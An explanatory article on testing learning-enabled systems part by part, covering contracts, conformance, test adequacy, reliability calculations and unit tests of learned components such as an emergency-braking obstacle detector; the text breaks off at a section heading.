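# Compositional Testing of Learning-Enabled Systems: From Component Tests to Claims About the Whole System

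## What does it mean to test a system part by part?

In compositional testing, engineers test each part of a system separately, then use the results to support a claim about the whole system. The practice is old in software and hardware engineering, where a part usually comes with a specification, which states what the part must do for every input it may receive. Machine learning has added parts whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote. To build a neural network that finds pedestrians in images, developers collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels closely enough.

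A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data. A *learning-enabled system* contains at least one learned component together with ordinary software, hardware or people. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ML-enabled system" instead, and counts the code that prepares the model's inputs or reformats its outputs as part of the learned component. This boundary matters in practice because a good network will still fail if the code that prepares its inputs swaps two colour channels.

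### An emergency brake in four parts

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because it is small and familiar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that carmakers had fulfilled a pledge to put it on nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. The system is at the lowest level of the standard classification of driving automation, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), because it intervenes only briefly and leaves the driving to the driver.

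Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, describe a simple example. A camera photographs the road ahead. An obstacle detector, the only learned part, uses a deep neural network to classify what is in the picture. A brake controller takes the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle and sets the acceleration and braking. The last part is the vehicle, with its transmission and brakes.

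The component requirement is that the detector detects an obstacle whenever one is in view. The system requirement is that the car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle. The first is about images and labels and the second is about distance and time, so meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. A car with a useless detector meets the system requirement on an empty road, and a car with an excellent detector may still violate it if its brakes are worn.

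Regulators mostly care about requirements of the second kind. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical version, in which the manufacturer must show with confidence *z* that the car stays at least *x* metres from the car in front in at least *y* per cent of cases. The pending US rule on emergency braking also applies to the whole car. According to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the rule would require the system to intervene at up to 90 miles per hour for a moving vehicle ahead and 45 for a pedestrian, and in November 2026 the road safety regulator proposed postponing the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

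### Levels of testing

Software testers have settled terms for the levels of testing, from a single part to a finished product. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies testers, sets them out in *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024). Component testing, or unit testing, examines parts in isolation. Component integration testing examines the interfaces and interactions between them. System testing examines the behaviour of the whole product. Two further levels cover the product's connections to outside systems and its readiness for its users. Cars are also tested in the field, meaning in a real vehicle on a test track or public road.

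| Level | What engineers run | A possible test of the emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One part alone | The detector finds the car in a stored image; the controller orders full braking when an obstacle is 30 metres away at 20 metres per second |
| Integration | Connected parts | The distance reaches the controller on time and in the unit that the controller expects |
| System | All parts together, often in a simulator | The car stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle throughout the run |
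| Field | A real vehicle | The same, with real brakes, weather and traffic |

The integration row covers faults in how parts work together. If the perception software outputs feet and the controller expects metres, each can pass all its own tests and the car will still brake at the wrong moment.

Learned components have made the terms for levels of testing less consistent. Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, add one level for the data and one for the trained model, and keep the term "component testing" for the parts that involve no AI. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, instead treat a test of the model as the counterpart of a unit test. The second usage is more convenient for discussing how parts relate to the whole. Under this usage, a *component test* is any test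 of one part in isolation, learned or not, and a *system test* is a test of the assembled system against a requirement on its overall behaviour.

Dussa-Zieger and colleagues also ask system testers to confirm that the model still performs as well inside the product as it did alone, a check that ordinary software seldom needs. This matters most when developers have altered the model since its component test, for example by compressing a network to make it smaller, because the network in the car is then not exactly the one that passed.

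### Open loop and closed loop

Tests also differ in where their inputs come from. In an *open-loop* or offline test, the inputs are fixed in advance. In a *closed-loop* or online test, each output changes the situation and therefore the next input. According to *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), developers usually test a network offline directly after training it, and online once they have built it into an application.

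For the obstacle detector, an open-loop test needs a set of images and a correct label for each. The detector can go wrong in two ways. A false negative is a missed obstacle, and a false positive is an obstacle reported where there is none. With *l* images in the test set, the error rate is

error rate = (false positives + false negatives) / *l*.

A closed-loop test needs a road, a car and the passage of time, real or simulated. An example with invented but realistic numbers illustrates the difference. A car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). Its camera takes ten images a second, so the car travels 2 metres between images. The controller starts full braking at the first detection within 40 metres and keeps braking until the car stops. Full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. If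 the detector finds the vehicle at 40 metres, the car stops 15 metres short of it. If the detector misses six images in a row from that point, braking begins at 28 metres and the car stops only 3 metres short, which violates the requirement.

In an open-loop test on 1,000 stored images, the same six misses give an error rate of 0.6 per cent, and that rate is the test's only result. The images were recorded while somebody else worked the brakes, so a miss does not change the next image. In the closed loop, the car is still at full speed after the sixth miss, and the next image shows the obstacle 12 metres nearer, a view that a recording of careful driving may not contain.

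Open-loop tests usually examine a component and closed-loop tests usually examine a whole system, but engineers can run either kind of test on either one. They can close the loop around the brake controller alone by giving it exact distances from a simple model of the car's motion. They can also replay a recorded drive through all the software, which is an open-loop test of nearly the whole system.

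Most closed-loop testing takes place in simulators, because tests on real roads are expensive, slow and often dangerous. Sorokin and colleagues tested one lane-keeping model, a network that steers a car along its lane, on the same 70-metre road with three curves in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. So although a system test is closer to the requirement that matters than a component test is, its result can depend on the simulator.

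### Why engineers test the parts first

The simplest reason to test a system part by part is that it saves time. Ul Haq and colleagues needed around 350 hours of simulation to collect results for more than 700 driving scenarios, or roughly half an hour per scenario. A detector running alone processes a stored image in a fraction of a second, and developers can reuse the same labelled images for every new version.

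Testing speed matters more for learned components than for most others because developers retrain them so often. As Vin and colleagues point out, any change to the system puts earlier system tests in doubt. An analysis by parts requires retesting only what changed, which saves time as long as the argument that joins the parts still holds. Suppose a retrained detector makes fewer mistakes overall but makes more of them in a row. The controller's old test results would still be true but might no longer be relevant.

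Testing a part alone also gives direct control over its inputs. Suppose an engineer wants to know what the brake controller does when the measured distance jumps from 60 metres to 12 between two readings. In a component test, the engineer enters both readings. In a system test, someone has to find a road scene that makes the camera and detector produce that jump, and there may be no obvious way to do so. Rare combinations of inputs, which trigger many software faults, are much easier to produce through a part's own interface than from outside the car.

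Testing each part separately also makes faults easier to locate. When a simulated car hits an obstacle, the fault may be in the camera model, the detector, the controller, the brakes or the simulator. A failed component test points to one part, and often to one input.

Sometimes a part has to be tested on its own because different people build the part and the system. Lewis and colleagues observe that a separate team or an outside contractor often builds the model, and that many organisations start from a model somebody else has already trained. The buyer then has to assess the part before there is a system to put it in. Suppliers may also provide evidence about their parts that a test of the whole car would not use. Vin and colleagues use a braking system as their example. The maker of its radar sensor guarantees accuracy for vehicles above a certain width, and the maker of its laser sensor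 guarantees accuracy when there is no rain or snow, but the learned camera system comes with no guarantee.

Finally, a split can make part of the problem small enough to finish. The brake controller takes two numbers. With speeds up to 50 metres per second and distances up to 200 metres, both in steps of 0.1, there are about a million possible pairs, and a computer can try them all. The detector is a different matter. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 1,800,000 values, and each value can take 256 levels. The number of possible images is

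256^(1000 × 600 × 3) = 256^1,800,000,

which has more than four million digits when written out. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera on a road will ever record, but nobody has a formula that picks out the rest. Dreossi and colleagues give this figure to explain why a search through the inputs of the whole system looks hopeless at first. Splitting the system confines the difficulty to one part, where it remains as large as before.

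Some properties can be tested only on the complete system. Lewis and colleagues sorted 80 groups of quality attributes, drawn from international standards and two earlier studies, and judged that 10 were of this kind. One is whether a product can share hardware with other products without harming them. Lewis and colleagues also argue that practitioners currently focus mainly on prediction quality. In their survey, accuracy and related measures made up about 19 per cent of the properties practitioners named, compared with about 6 per cent for each of the next three. The survey had only 22 respondents, all invited, so it is weak evidence about the industry, but it fits the complaint that model developers often don't receive the requirements for the system their model will be part of.

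### What the parts leave open

Part-by-part testing has considerable theoretical support for software with complete specifications. Van Cuyck, van Arragon and Tretmans (2024), in *Testing Compositionality*, use "compositionality" to mean that if all the components pass their tests, the whole system passes too. This property depends on a proved condition on how the components' specifications fit together. Engineers often write such specifications as contracts, which state what a part may assume about its inputs and what it must then deliver.

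The obstacle detector fits this scheme badly. "Detect the obstacle" is clear enough to a person, but it does not specify whether the right answer is yes or no for each of those images. The labels give the answer for a few thousand of them. The controller can be right on every pair of numbers in its range, whereas the detector passes if its error rate on a chosen set of images is one that somebody has judged acceptable.

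A manufacturer may have a detector that misses six images in a thousand, a controller with no known fault, and brakes that meet their rating. It still cannot tell from these results whether the car will stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle, because that depends on which images the detector misses and what the car is doing at the time. The general question is what engineers can conclude about a whole system when every part has passed its own tests and one of the parts is learned.

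## When do passed component tests guarantee anything about the whole?

For ordinary software, engineers can argue validly from component tests to a claim about the whole system if they also prove that the system meets its specification whenever every component meets its own. The tests then provide evidence that each component does. Kenneth McMillan sets out this argument in the documentation for Ivy, a tool for specifying software components and checking code against the specifications. Because the proof concerns only specifications, engineers can finish it before anyone has written the components. They can also switch to a different supplier's component without redoing the proof, as long as it meets the same specification.

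McMillan also argues that if the system violates its specification, at least one component must violate its own, so component testing can find the fault. In the mix-up of feet and metres, perception software that outputs feet fails its own component test if its specification requires metres. If the two specifications require different units, the proof fails, which exposes the problem without a test.

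Ivy generates component tests from the specification. It gives the component random inputs that satisfy the component's assumptions and checks whether the specification allows each output. McMillan uses random inputs because people may bring their own bias to test cases they write by hand. A tester who pictures normal driving may never try an obstacle 12 metres away at 50 metres per second.

### Contracts

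When engineers write the specifications as contracts, the proof has a standard form. A *contract* is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of assumptions about a component's inputs and G is the set of guarantees about how its outputs relate to those inputs. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) compares a contract to a manufacturer's data sheet, which lists what a part will do as long as its surroundings stay within stated limits.

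*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines contracts formally. It treats a component as the set of all its possible behaviours, and its environment as another component. A component implements the contract (A, G) if it satisfies G in every environment that satisfies A. If the environment violates A, the component can do anything without breaching the contract.

The definition also determines when one component can safely replace another. A stricter contract has weaker assumptions, stronger guarantees or both, and any component that implements it also implements the looser one. If everything else is equal, a brake controller that works at speeds up to 60 metres per second can therefore replace one whose contract covers speeds only up to 50.

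The basic *assume-guarantee rule* combines two components. Let P be the requirement on the system:

1. Component 1 satisfies P in every environment that satisfies A.
2. Component 2 satisfies A.
3. Therefore components 1 and 2 together satisfy P.

For the emergency brake, P might be that the car stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle, and A might be that every distance reading is within 1 metre of the true distance. Engineers would test the controller and brakes with readings that are wrong by up to a metre, and test the distance sensor against a tape measure. If the sensor is wrong by 2 metres, the car may still stop in time, but the argument no longer supports that conclusion. A manufacturer can write a guarantee like A for a radar sensor, but one for a learned detector is hard even to word.

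### A worked example

Rouquette and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. Component M turns an input *i* into an output *o*, and component M′ turns *o* into a final output *o*′.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| M | −2 ≤ *i* ≤ 2 | *o* ≤ *i* ≤ 2*o* + 2 |
| M′ | −1 ≤ *o* ≤ 0.2 | *o*′ ≤ *o* |

The aim is a contract for the pair that mentions only *i* and *o*′. M's guarantee sets an upper limit on *o*, which is *i*. It also sets a lower limit, because *i* ≤ 2*o* + 2 rearranges to *o* ≥ *i*/2 − 1. For any given *i*, then,

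*i*/2 − 1 ≤ *o* ≤ *i*.

M′ needs all the values in this range to lie between −1 and 0.2. The upper limit is at most 0.2 only if *i* ≤ 0.2, and the lower limit is at least −1 only if *i* ≥ 0. The assumption for the pair is therefore 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 0.2. The pair guarantees *o*′ ≤ *i* because *o*′ ≤ *o* and *o* ≤ *i*.

The pair accepts a range of inputs only a twentieth as wide as M's. With *i* = 1, for instance, M may correctly output anything from −0.5 to 1. If it outputs 0.7, M meets its contract, but M′ receives an input outside its assumption and could output anything. The pair could therefore fail even if both components passed every possible test of their contracts.

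Now suppose that M's guarantee is only −3 ≤ *o* ≤ 3. M may then output 3, but M′ accepts nothing above 0.2, and no assumption about *i* can prevent this mismatch. When Rouquette and colleagues entered these contracts into Pacti, a tool that calculates with contracts, it flagged M's guarantee as too weak for M′. The proof can use only what the contract guarantees, even if M's code is unchanged and its outputs always suit M′ in practice. Another supplier's version of M could meet the weaker contract and still output 3.

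Engineers can also work backward from the system's contract to calculate the contract of a missing component. In another example from Rouquette and colleagues, a system must turn *i* into 2*i* + 1 whenever *i* is between −1 and 1, and an existing component doubles its input. Pacti calculates that the missing component must accept any value from −2 to 2 and add 1 to it. Testers can then test the missing component against this requirement.

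### Components that feed each other

In the example, information flows only from M to M′, but in a car it flows in a circle, because the braking changes the next image. Contracts for components in a circle can support a false conclusion. Suppose that component 1 outputs *y* = 0 whenever its input *x* is 0, and component 2 outputs *x* = 0 whenever its input *y* is 0. These contracts do not guarantee that both signals stay at 0, because *x* = *y* = 1 also satisfies them when neither assumption holds. For this reason, Incer and colleagues do not let Pacti combine components that feed each other if both components' assumptions depend on the signals they exchange.

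The usual way around this problem is induction over time steps. If the first outputs are acceptable, and each component produces an acceptable output whenever all its earlier inputs were acceptable, then every later output is acceptable too. This requires a guarantee that holds at every step. A component that gives an acceptable output 994 times in 1,000 doesn't provide one, because after the first bad output the argument supports no conclusion about later outputs.

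### Communicating state machines

Researchers have worked out the conditions for composition in most detail for state machines, a common model for communication protocols and control software. A state machine is always in one of a set of states, and each input can produce an output and move it to another state. In *conformance testing*, testers compare an implementation with a specification written as a state machine.

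Under ioco, a widely used definition of conformance, an implementation may produce only the outputs that its specification allows after each sequence of events in the specification. It may respond in any way to inputs that the specification leaves out. *Compositional Testing with IOCO* (van der Bijl, Rensink and Tretmans, 2003) showed that, under certain restrictions, a system built from fully conforming components also conforms.

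Kanso and Chebaro (2014), in *Compositional Testing for FSM-Based Models*, use a coffee machine to show why restrictions are necessary. A money component takes a coin and orders coffee from a drink component, which sends back an error message if something goes wrong. The money component's specification doesn't cover this message, so its developer was free to respond with a refund. Each component conforms to its own specification, but the assembled machine violates the combined specification, which allows no refund at that point. Customers would probably welcome the refund, but the same gap would also have allowed the machine to lock up and keep the coin.

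The gap disappears if each specification lists the allowed responses to every input in every state. Such a specification is *input-enabled*, and Kanso and Chebaro prove that conformance of the components then implies conformance of the system. They point out that input-enabled specifications are often hard to obtain, because systems usually accept too many inputs. Later work requires only that each specification cover the messages that the other component may send under its own specification.

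Kanso and Chebaro also offer a way to avoid the condition. Testers start from the specification of the whole system and keep only the behaviour that involves the component under test. If every component conforms to its part of the system's specification, the system conforms, even when the component specifications are not input-enabled. In one version of the coffee machine, the specification requires the money component to do nothing after an error message, so testing that component alone exposes the refund as a fault.

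This approach also makes component tests more relevant. Kanso and Chebaro describe a program that averages students' grades using a calculator component. A test of the calculator alone might cover square roots and subtraction but miss cases of addition and division on grades from 0 to 20, which are all the program needs. They attribute the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to the same kind of omission, because engineers had tested one of its software components only for the earlier Ariane 4.

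### How much component testing is enough?

Even with a valid proof about specifications, testers must still decide when they have tested each component enough. An *adequacy criterion* is a rule for deciding this, such as "stop when every statement in the program has run at least once". In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) proposed eight axioms that any reasonable criterion should satisfy, two of them about parts and wholes.

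Under the axiom of *antidecomposition*, tests can be adequate for a program without being adequate for a component inside it. Weyuker's example is a program with a sorting routine that receives only data already in order. Even thorough testing of the program would never make the routine sort anything. This matters when someone reuses the routine elsewhere.

Under the axiom of *anticomposition*, tests can be adequate for a program P, and their outputs can be adequate tests for a program Q, yet the original tests can be inadequate for P followed by Q, because joining two programs creates combinations that neither has alone. Suppose P and Q each contain one decision with two branches. Two tests can cover both branches of each program, but the joined program may have four paths, and the tests cover only two. With ten such programs in a row, two tests can still cover every branch, while the number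 of paths rises to 1,024.

Weyuker notes that anticomposition does not hold for criteria that count only statements or branches. If the tests run every branch of P, and P's outputs on those tests run every branch of Q, then the tests run every branch of the joined program. Tests that are adequate for both parts in this way are therefore adequate for the whole, but only because these criteria don't count combinations of branches.

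The axioms are compatible with McMillan's argument because they concern how thoroughly testers have examined a program, while the argument concerns what follows if the components are correct. If testers could try every input to every component, they would know whether each one met its specification and would not need to judge whether their tests were adequate.

Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, agrees that these two axioms are true but finds them of limited use for three reasons. They treat components as blocks of statements that run in sequence, which is not how modern software calls its parts. They establish only that bad cases exist, so they describe the worst case rather than the usual one. They also treat adequacy as complete satisfaction of a criterion, which testers rarely achieve.

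Rosenblum instead defines adequacy relative to the program that uses the component. A criterion divides the component's possible inputs into groups, for example by which statement they run, and requires at least one test from each group. A test set that meets this requirement is adequate for the component alone. To be adequate for the component's use in a particular program, a test set must include, from every group that contains inputs the program can send, at least one of those inputs.

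Rosenblum proves that tests can be adequate for a component alone but not for its use in a system, or vice versa. Suppose a brake controller goes into a shuttle bus that never exceeds 8 metres per second. Its developer may have run the instruction for full braking only at motorway speeds, in which case the tests are adequate for the controller alone but not for the shuttle. Tests at shuttle speeds have the opposite weakness, because they may never run the instructions for motorway driving. System tests can also miss parts of a component, because a long series of simulated drives may satisfy a criterion for the whole program while sending the component only one group of inputs.

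Rosenblum acknowledges that the supplier of an off-the-shelf component doesn't know which programs will use it. Each new customer may therefore require new tests. Weyuker had considered making test adequacy depend on the intended use but decided against it, because people find uses for features that were "never going to be used". Weyuker suggests adding a restriction to the specification if testers have examined a program only for certain environments. The assumption in a contract serves this purpose, and a new customer can check whether their own use satisfies it.

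### Testing on the right inputs in the right proportions

Tests can give a component every relevant kind of input but in the wrong proportions. In *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, Hamlet, Mason and Woit explain this problem by comparing software components with mechanical parts. A mechanical part's reliability depends on its physical surroundings, so a manufacturer can state it for any use within given limits. Software's reliability depends on which inputs arrive and how often, and they call these frequencies the operational profile. When one component passes its outputs to another, the second component's profile depends on the first, and the second component's developer had no way to test on that profile.

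Testers who choose inputs at random need about 46,000 runs without a failure to support, with 99 per cent confidence, the claim that a component fails less than once in 10,000 runs, because a component that fails exactly that often would survive 46,000 runs with probability 0.9999^46,000 ≈ 0.01. But the result applies only to inputs that arrive in the same proportions as in the test, so it may reveal very little about a system in which another component supplies them in different proportions.

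As a partial remedy, Hamlet and colleagues propose that the developer divide the possible inputs into ranges, called subdomains, and publish a separate failure rate for each. The system designer then works out how often inputs will fall into each subdomain and weights the failure rates accordingly.

In their example, component A calculates √|*x* − 13| for whole numbers between −65,535 and 65,535 and passes the result to component B. A's failure rate is 0.01 for negative inputs, 0 for an input of zero and 0.001 for positive inputs. These three kinds make up 30, 10 and 60 per cent of its inputs. A's reliability, the probability that it does not fail on a run, is therefore

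0.3 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.999 = 0.996.

To find out what B will receive, the designer runs A on 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive inputs and counts how many outputs fall into each of B's subdomains. An input of zero always gives √13 (about 3.6). The designer then weights the counts by the same 30, 10 and 60 per cent.

| B's subdomain | B's failure rate | Share of B's inputs that come from A |
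|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 0 | 0.102 |
| 11 to 100 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Above 100 | 0.02 | 0.757 |

B can fail only in the last subdomain, so its reliability after A is 1 − 0.757 × 0.02 = 0.985. The reliability of A followed by B is 0.996 × 0.985 = 0.981. Hamlet and colleagues give a lower figure, 0.883, because they count an input of zero as a certain failure in one term of their sum.

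A single published reliability figure for B would have been misleading. If B's developer had drawn test inputs evenly from the whole range, about half would have been zero or less, and B's measured reliability would have been about 0.94. B is more reliable than that when it runs after A. But if A returned the negative square root, all of B's inputs would fall into its worst subdomain and its reliability would drop to 0.90. Hamlet and colleagues write that a sequence can magnify the second component's failures "to an arbitrary degree".

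The method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each subdomain. B's last subdomain runs from 101 to 65,535, but A never outputs more than about 256. B's failure rate of 0.02 means that it fails on roughly 1,300 of the numbers in that subdomain. If those are the lowest 1,300, B will fail on every output above 100 that A sends it, which is about three runs in four, while the calculation predicts fewer than two failures in a hundred. If B's faults all lie above A's range, B will never fail on A's output.

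Narrower subdomains would reveal the difference. More generally, according to *Component-Based Software Development*, the accuracy of such calculations depends heavily on how developers choose the subdomains. With only a few, each failure rate is an average over inputs on which the component may behave very differently. With only one, the designer is back to combining a single failure rate per component, which doesn't represent the component.

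A second weakness is that the designer finds B's inputs by running A. If A is faulty, some of the outputs the designer counts will be wrong, and so will the estimate of what B receives. Hamlet and colleagues report ways to make the resulting errors fall on the safe side, but say the problem needs more work.

They also assume a formal specification that determines whether each output is right. When the inputs are whole numbers and such a specification exists, a developer can easily test narrower and narrower ranges. The developer of an obstacle detector has no such specification and no obvious way to divide images into ranges.

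## What can a unit test of a learned component establish?

A unit test of a learned component can show, with a stated confidence, how often the component errs on inputs like those in the test. Nobody has managed to write a full specification for most learned components, so a unit test cannot show that they meet one.

### Why "detects pedestrians" has no specification

A sorting routine is correct if its output contains the same items as its input, in increasing order. A tester can check any output against this specification, including outputs for inputs that nobody thought of in advance. The equivalent for a pedestrian detector would be a rule that determines from the 1,800,000 values in a colour image whether a pedestrian is in view. Anyone who had such a rule could use it in the car instead of a neural network.

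"Pedestrian" describes something on the road, and an image does not always show what is there, so a longer or cleverer rule would not fully solve the problem. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus can produce nearly the same pixels as a person standing in front of the bus. A distant pedestrian may fill only four pixels. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as someone pushing a bicycle or a foot visible under a parked van.

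Testers therefore use examples in place of a specification. For a pedestrian detector, annotators mark the pedestrians in a few thousand images, and their labels count as the right answers. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a requirement of this kind as an evaluation dataset, a set of measures and a threshold for each measure. The detector might have to find 99 per cent of the labelled pedestrians and raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 images. A computer can check this requirement, but the labels give the right answers only for the images in the dataset.

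Alenezi describes a pass as a "confidence-bounded judgment" because the dataset is a sample. A test procedure is sound at level δ if it accepts an unacceptable model with probability at most δ. Even an unaltered model that met its thresholds last year may miss them now if its surroundings have changed.

### Accuracy on held-out examples

The most common component test measures accuracy on *held-out* examples, which developers did not use for training. A network can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how accurate it will be on new ones.

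A clean result, meaning no errors, limits the error rate by the same calculation that gave 46,000 runs for ordinary software. With *n* independent images and 95 per cent confidence, the largest error rate *p* that is still plausible follows from

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A clean result on 3,000 images is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 0.1 per cent. At ten images a second, the detector processes 36,000 images an hour, so it could make up to 36 errors an hour. To support a claim of less than one error an hour, the detector would have to process about 108,000 labelled test images without an error. For less than one error in 1,000 hours, it would have to process about 108 million.

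Few detectors complete a test without an error. The one in the braking example missed six of 1,000 images, so at the same confidence its true error rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent.

### When the test images are the wrong ones

The bound of 3/*n* holds only if the test images are independent. Consecutive images from one drive are nearly identical, so a detector that works on the first will probably work on the next hundred. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 30 drives, and the detector either works on all the images in a drive or fails on many of them. The test then contains only 30 independent observations, and a result with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent of drives. Real test sets fall between this case and full independence, so their image count overstates the evidence.

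Test images can also be too similar to the training images. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) measures this effect for end-to-end driving models, which plan the car's path directly from sensor data. The original split kept the test drives out of the training data, but many of the test streets also appeared in the training drives. One model, DiffusionDrive, scored 6.01 points higher with this split than with one that kept training and test drives geographically apart. The difference was 6.93 points at test places that also had a training drive in the original split, and 0.69 at the other places, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

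With large language models, testers often cannot rule out overlap between test and training data. A respondent to the survey by Lewis and colleagues pointed out that nobody can guarantee clean test data for a model whose training data is unknown.

The test must also include each kind of image in the same proportion as in use, just as tests of any software component should follow its operational profile. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 images show night scenes, but the car does a third of its driving at night. The clean result still bounds the error rate for the mix of images in the test. For night scenes alone, *n* is 60 and the bound is 5 per cent, or 1,800 errors in an hour of night driving.

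### Scores on chosen subsets

Testers can partly address this problem by scoring subsets separately, such as night scenes, children or people in wheelchairs. A pass then supports a separate bound for each subset, much like the published failure rates for subdomains. Each bound depends on the number of images in the subset, so testers need to deliberately collect images of rare conditions. They must also think of each subset in advance. If the detector fails on people carrying umbrellas and nobody has labelled umbrellas, those failures show up only as part of the overall average.

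A good score on the weakest subset may not last either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines what happens when the link between the source of the data and the correct label changes, as it could if one hospital supplied most of the positive cases in training but few of them later. A model's accuracy on its worst subgroup before the change did not reliably predict its accuracy on the worst subgroup afterwards.

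### Tests of expected behaviour

Some tests examine particular behaviours instead of average accuracy. The best-known scheme is CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 for language software. It is easy to adapt to images.

A *minimum functionality test* consists of simple cases that any acceptable model should get right. For a pedestrian detector, one case could be an adult in daylight on an empty road 10 metres ahead. A failure is alarming, but a pass shows only that the detector handles the listed cases. Because testers picked those cases by hand, a pass does not bound the error rate in traffic.

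An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as changing the colour of a pedestrian's coat. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a model that decides whether two questions are equivalent. The model still gave the right answer when they misspelt "How" as "Htow", but switched to the wrong one when they misspelt "medicine" as "medicwne". A pass means that the model's output stayed the same under the changes tested, on the inputs tested.

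A *directional expectation test* changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. If a tester moves a pedestrian closer to the camera, the box that the detector draws around the person should get taller. A pass shows that the output changes in the right direction, but the box may still be the wrong size.

Invariance and directional tests are simple cases of *metamorphic testing*, in which testers check that a known relation holds between the outputs for related inputs. For instance, if they mirror a road image from left to right, every pedestrian the detector reports should move to the mirrored position. Metamorphic tests need no labels, so testers can run them on millions of images without first marking where the pedestrians are.

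However, a pass shows only consistency, which is weaker than correctness. A detector that never reports a pedestrian passes every mirror test. The relation may also be slightly wrong, since a mirrored road has traffic on the other side and signs with reversed lettering.

### Robustness to perturbation

In a *robustness test*, testers degrade the input and measure how much performance drops. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, using blur, noise, weather, blocked views and other kinds of damage. It reports a model's errors on damaged images as a percentage of a reference model's errors, so lower is better.

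On one set of questions with undamaged images, Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7 per cent correctly, InternVL3.5-4B 86.3 per cent, and the reference model 85.3 per cent. The first two models therefore made about 63 and 93 per cent as many errors as the reference model. With damaged images, their relative errors were 62.9 and 98.3 per cent, so damage changed their standing against the reference model very little. A low relative error does not bound the absolute error rate, however, because the reference model may also do badly in fog.

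Randomly corrupting an input is also a milder test than deliberately searching for a change that makes the model fail. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) distinguish testing for such inputs from *verification*, which aims to prove that none exist within a small region around a given input. A successful proof covers every image in that region, far more than any test could try, but it applies only to the region around that one labelled image. At the time, exact methods worked only on small networks.

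### Does neuron coverage measure the quality of a test set?

Statement coverage is little help in judging a test set for a neural network, because a single image usually runs all the code. The simplest substitute, *neuron coverage*, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The rationale, as Huang and colleagues explain it, is that higher coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, so fewer faults should remain undetected.

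Ren and colleagues tested this idea on language models with seven coverage measures. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that it still classified correctly or 5,000 that it now misclassified. If coverage indicated the ability to reveal errors, the misclassified texts should have raised it much more. The difference was only 0.32 per cent. Nearly all the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not the model classified them correctly. Some measures could barely rise because, at low thresholds, the original texts had already activated practically every neuron in one of the models.

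Coverage did better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, it ranked a varied set of texts above sets of altered copies of a small sample. This result depends on the assumption that the copies were less varied, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute that assumption in a review of an earlier study with the same design. They chose 100 images spread evenly over a standard test set and made altered copies of them. The copies kept most of the full set's variety, as measured by the network's internal activity.

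Kim and colleagues also found a basic flaw in a leading measure called NLC, which uses the variance of neuron outputs. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with the values 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so extra testing lowers the score. NLC's inventors avoided this by ignoring any test that would reduce the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42 per cent.

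Coverage may help testers notice a repetitive test set, but high coverage is poor evidence that a network has few faults. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by the faults the tests expose, including faults that researchers plant on purpose.

### Properties other than accuracy

Some requirements on a learned component can be as exact as those on any other software. Testers can check "Return an answer within 100 milliseconds on this processor" without labels, although they still have to try enough inputs. The quality model by Lewis and colleagues lists 30 testable properties of learned components in seven categories. These properties include response time, memory use and ease of deployment, as well as correctness, fairness and privacy.

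Of the 80 groups of attributes behind the list, developers can test 44 on the component. For 40 of these 44, the component must also meet requirements set by the system. For example, a developer can measure a detector's response time in isolation, but needs to know the car's speed and braking distance to decide whether the detector is fast enough. Survey respondents rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important properties, and resistance to malicious use as the hardest to test.

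They put *reproducibility* among the five easiest. A training procedure is reproducible if running it again on similar data produces a model that works the same way. This is easy to test if the developer only compares accuracy, but two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently.

### Equal scores, different models

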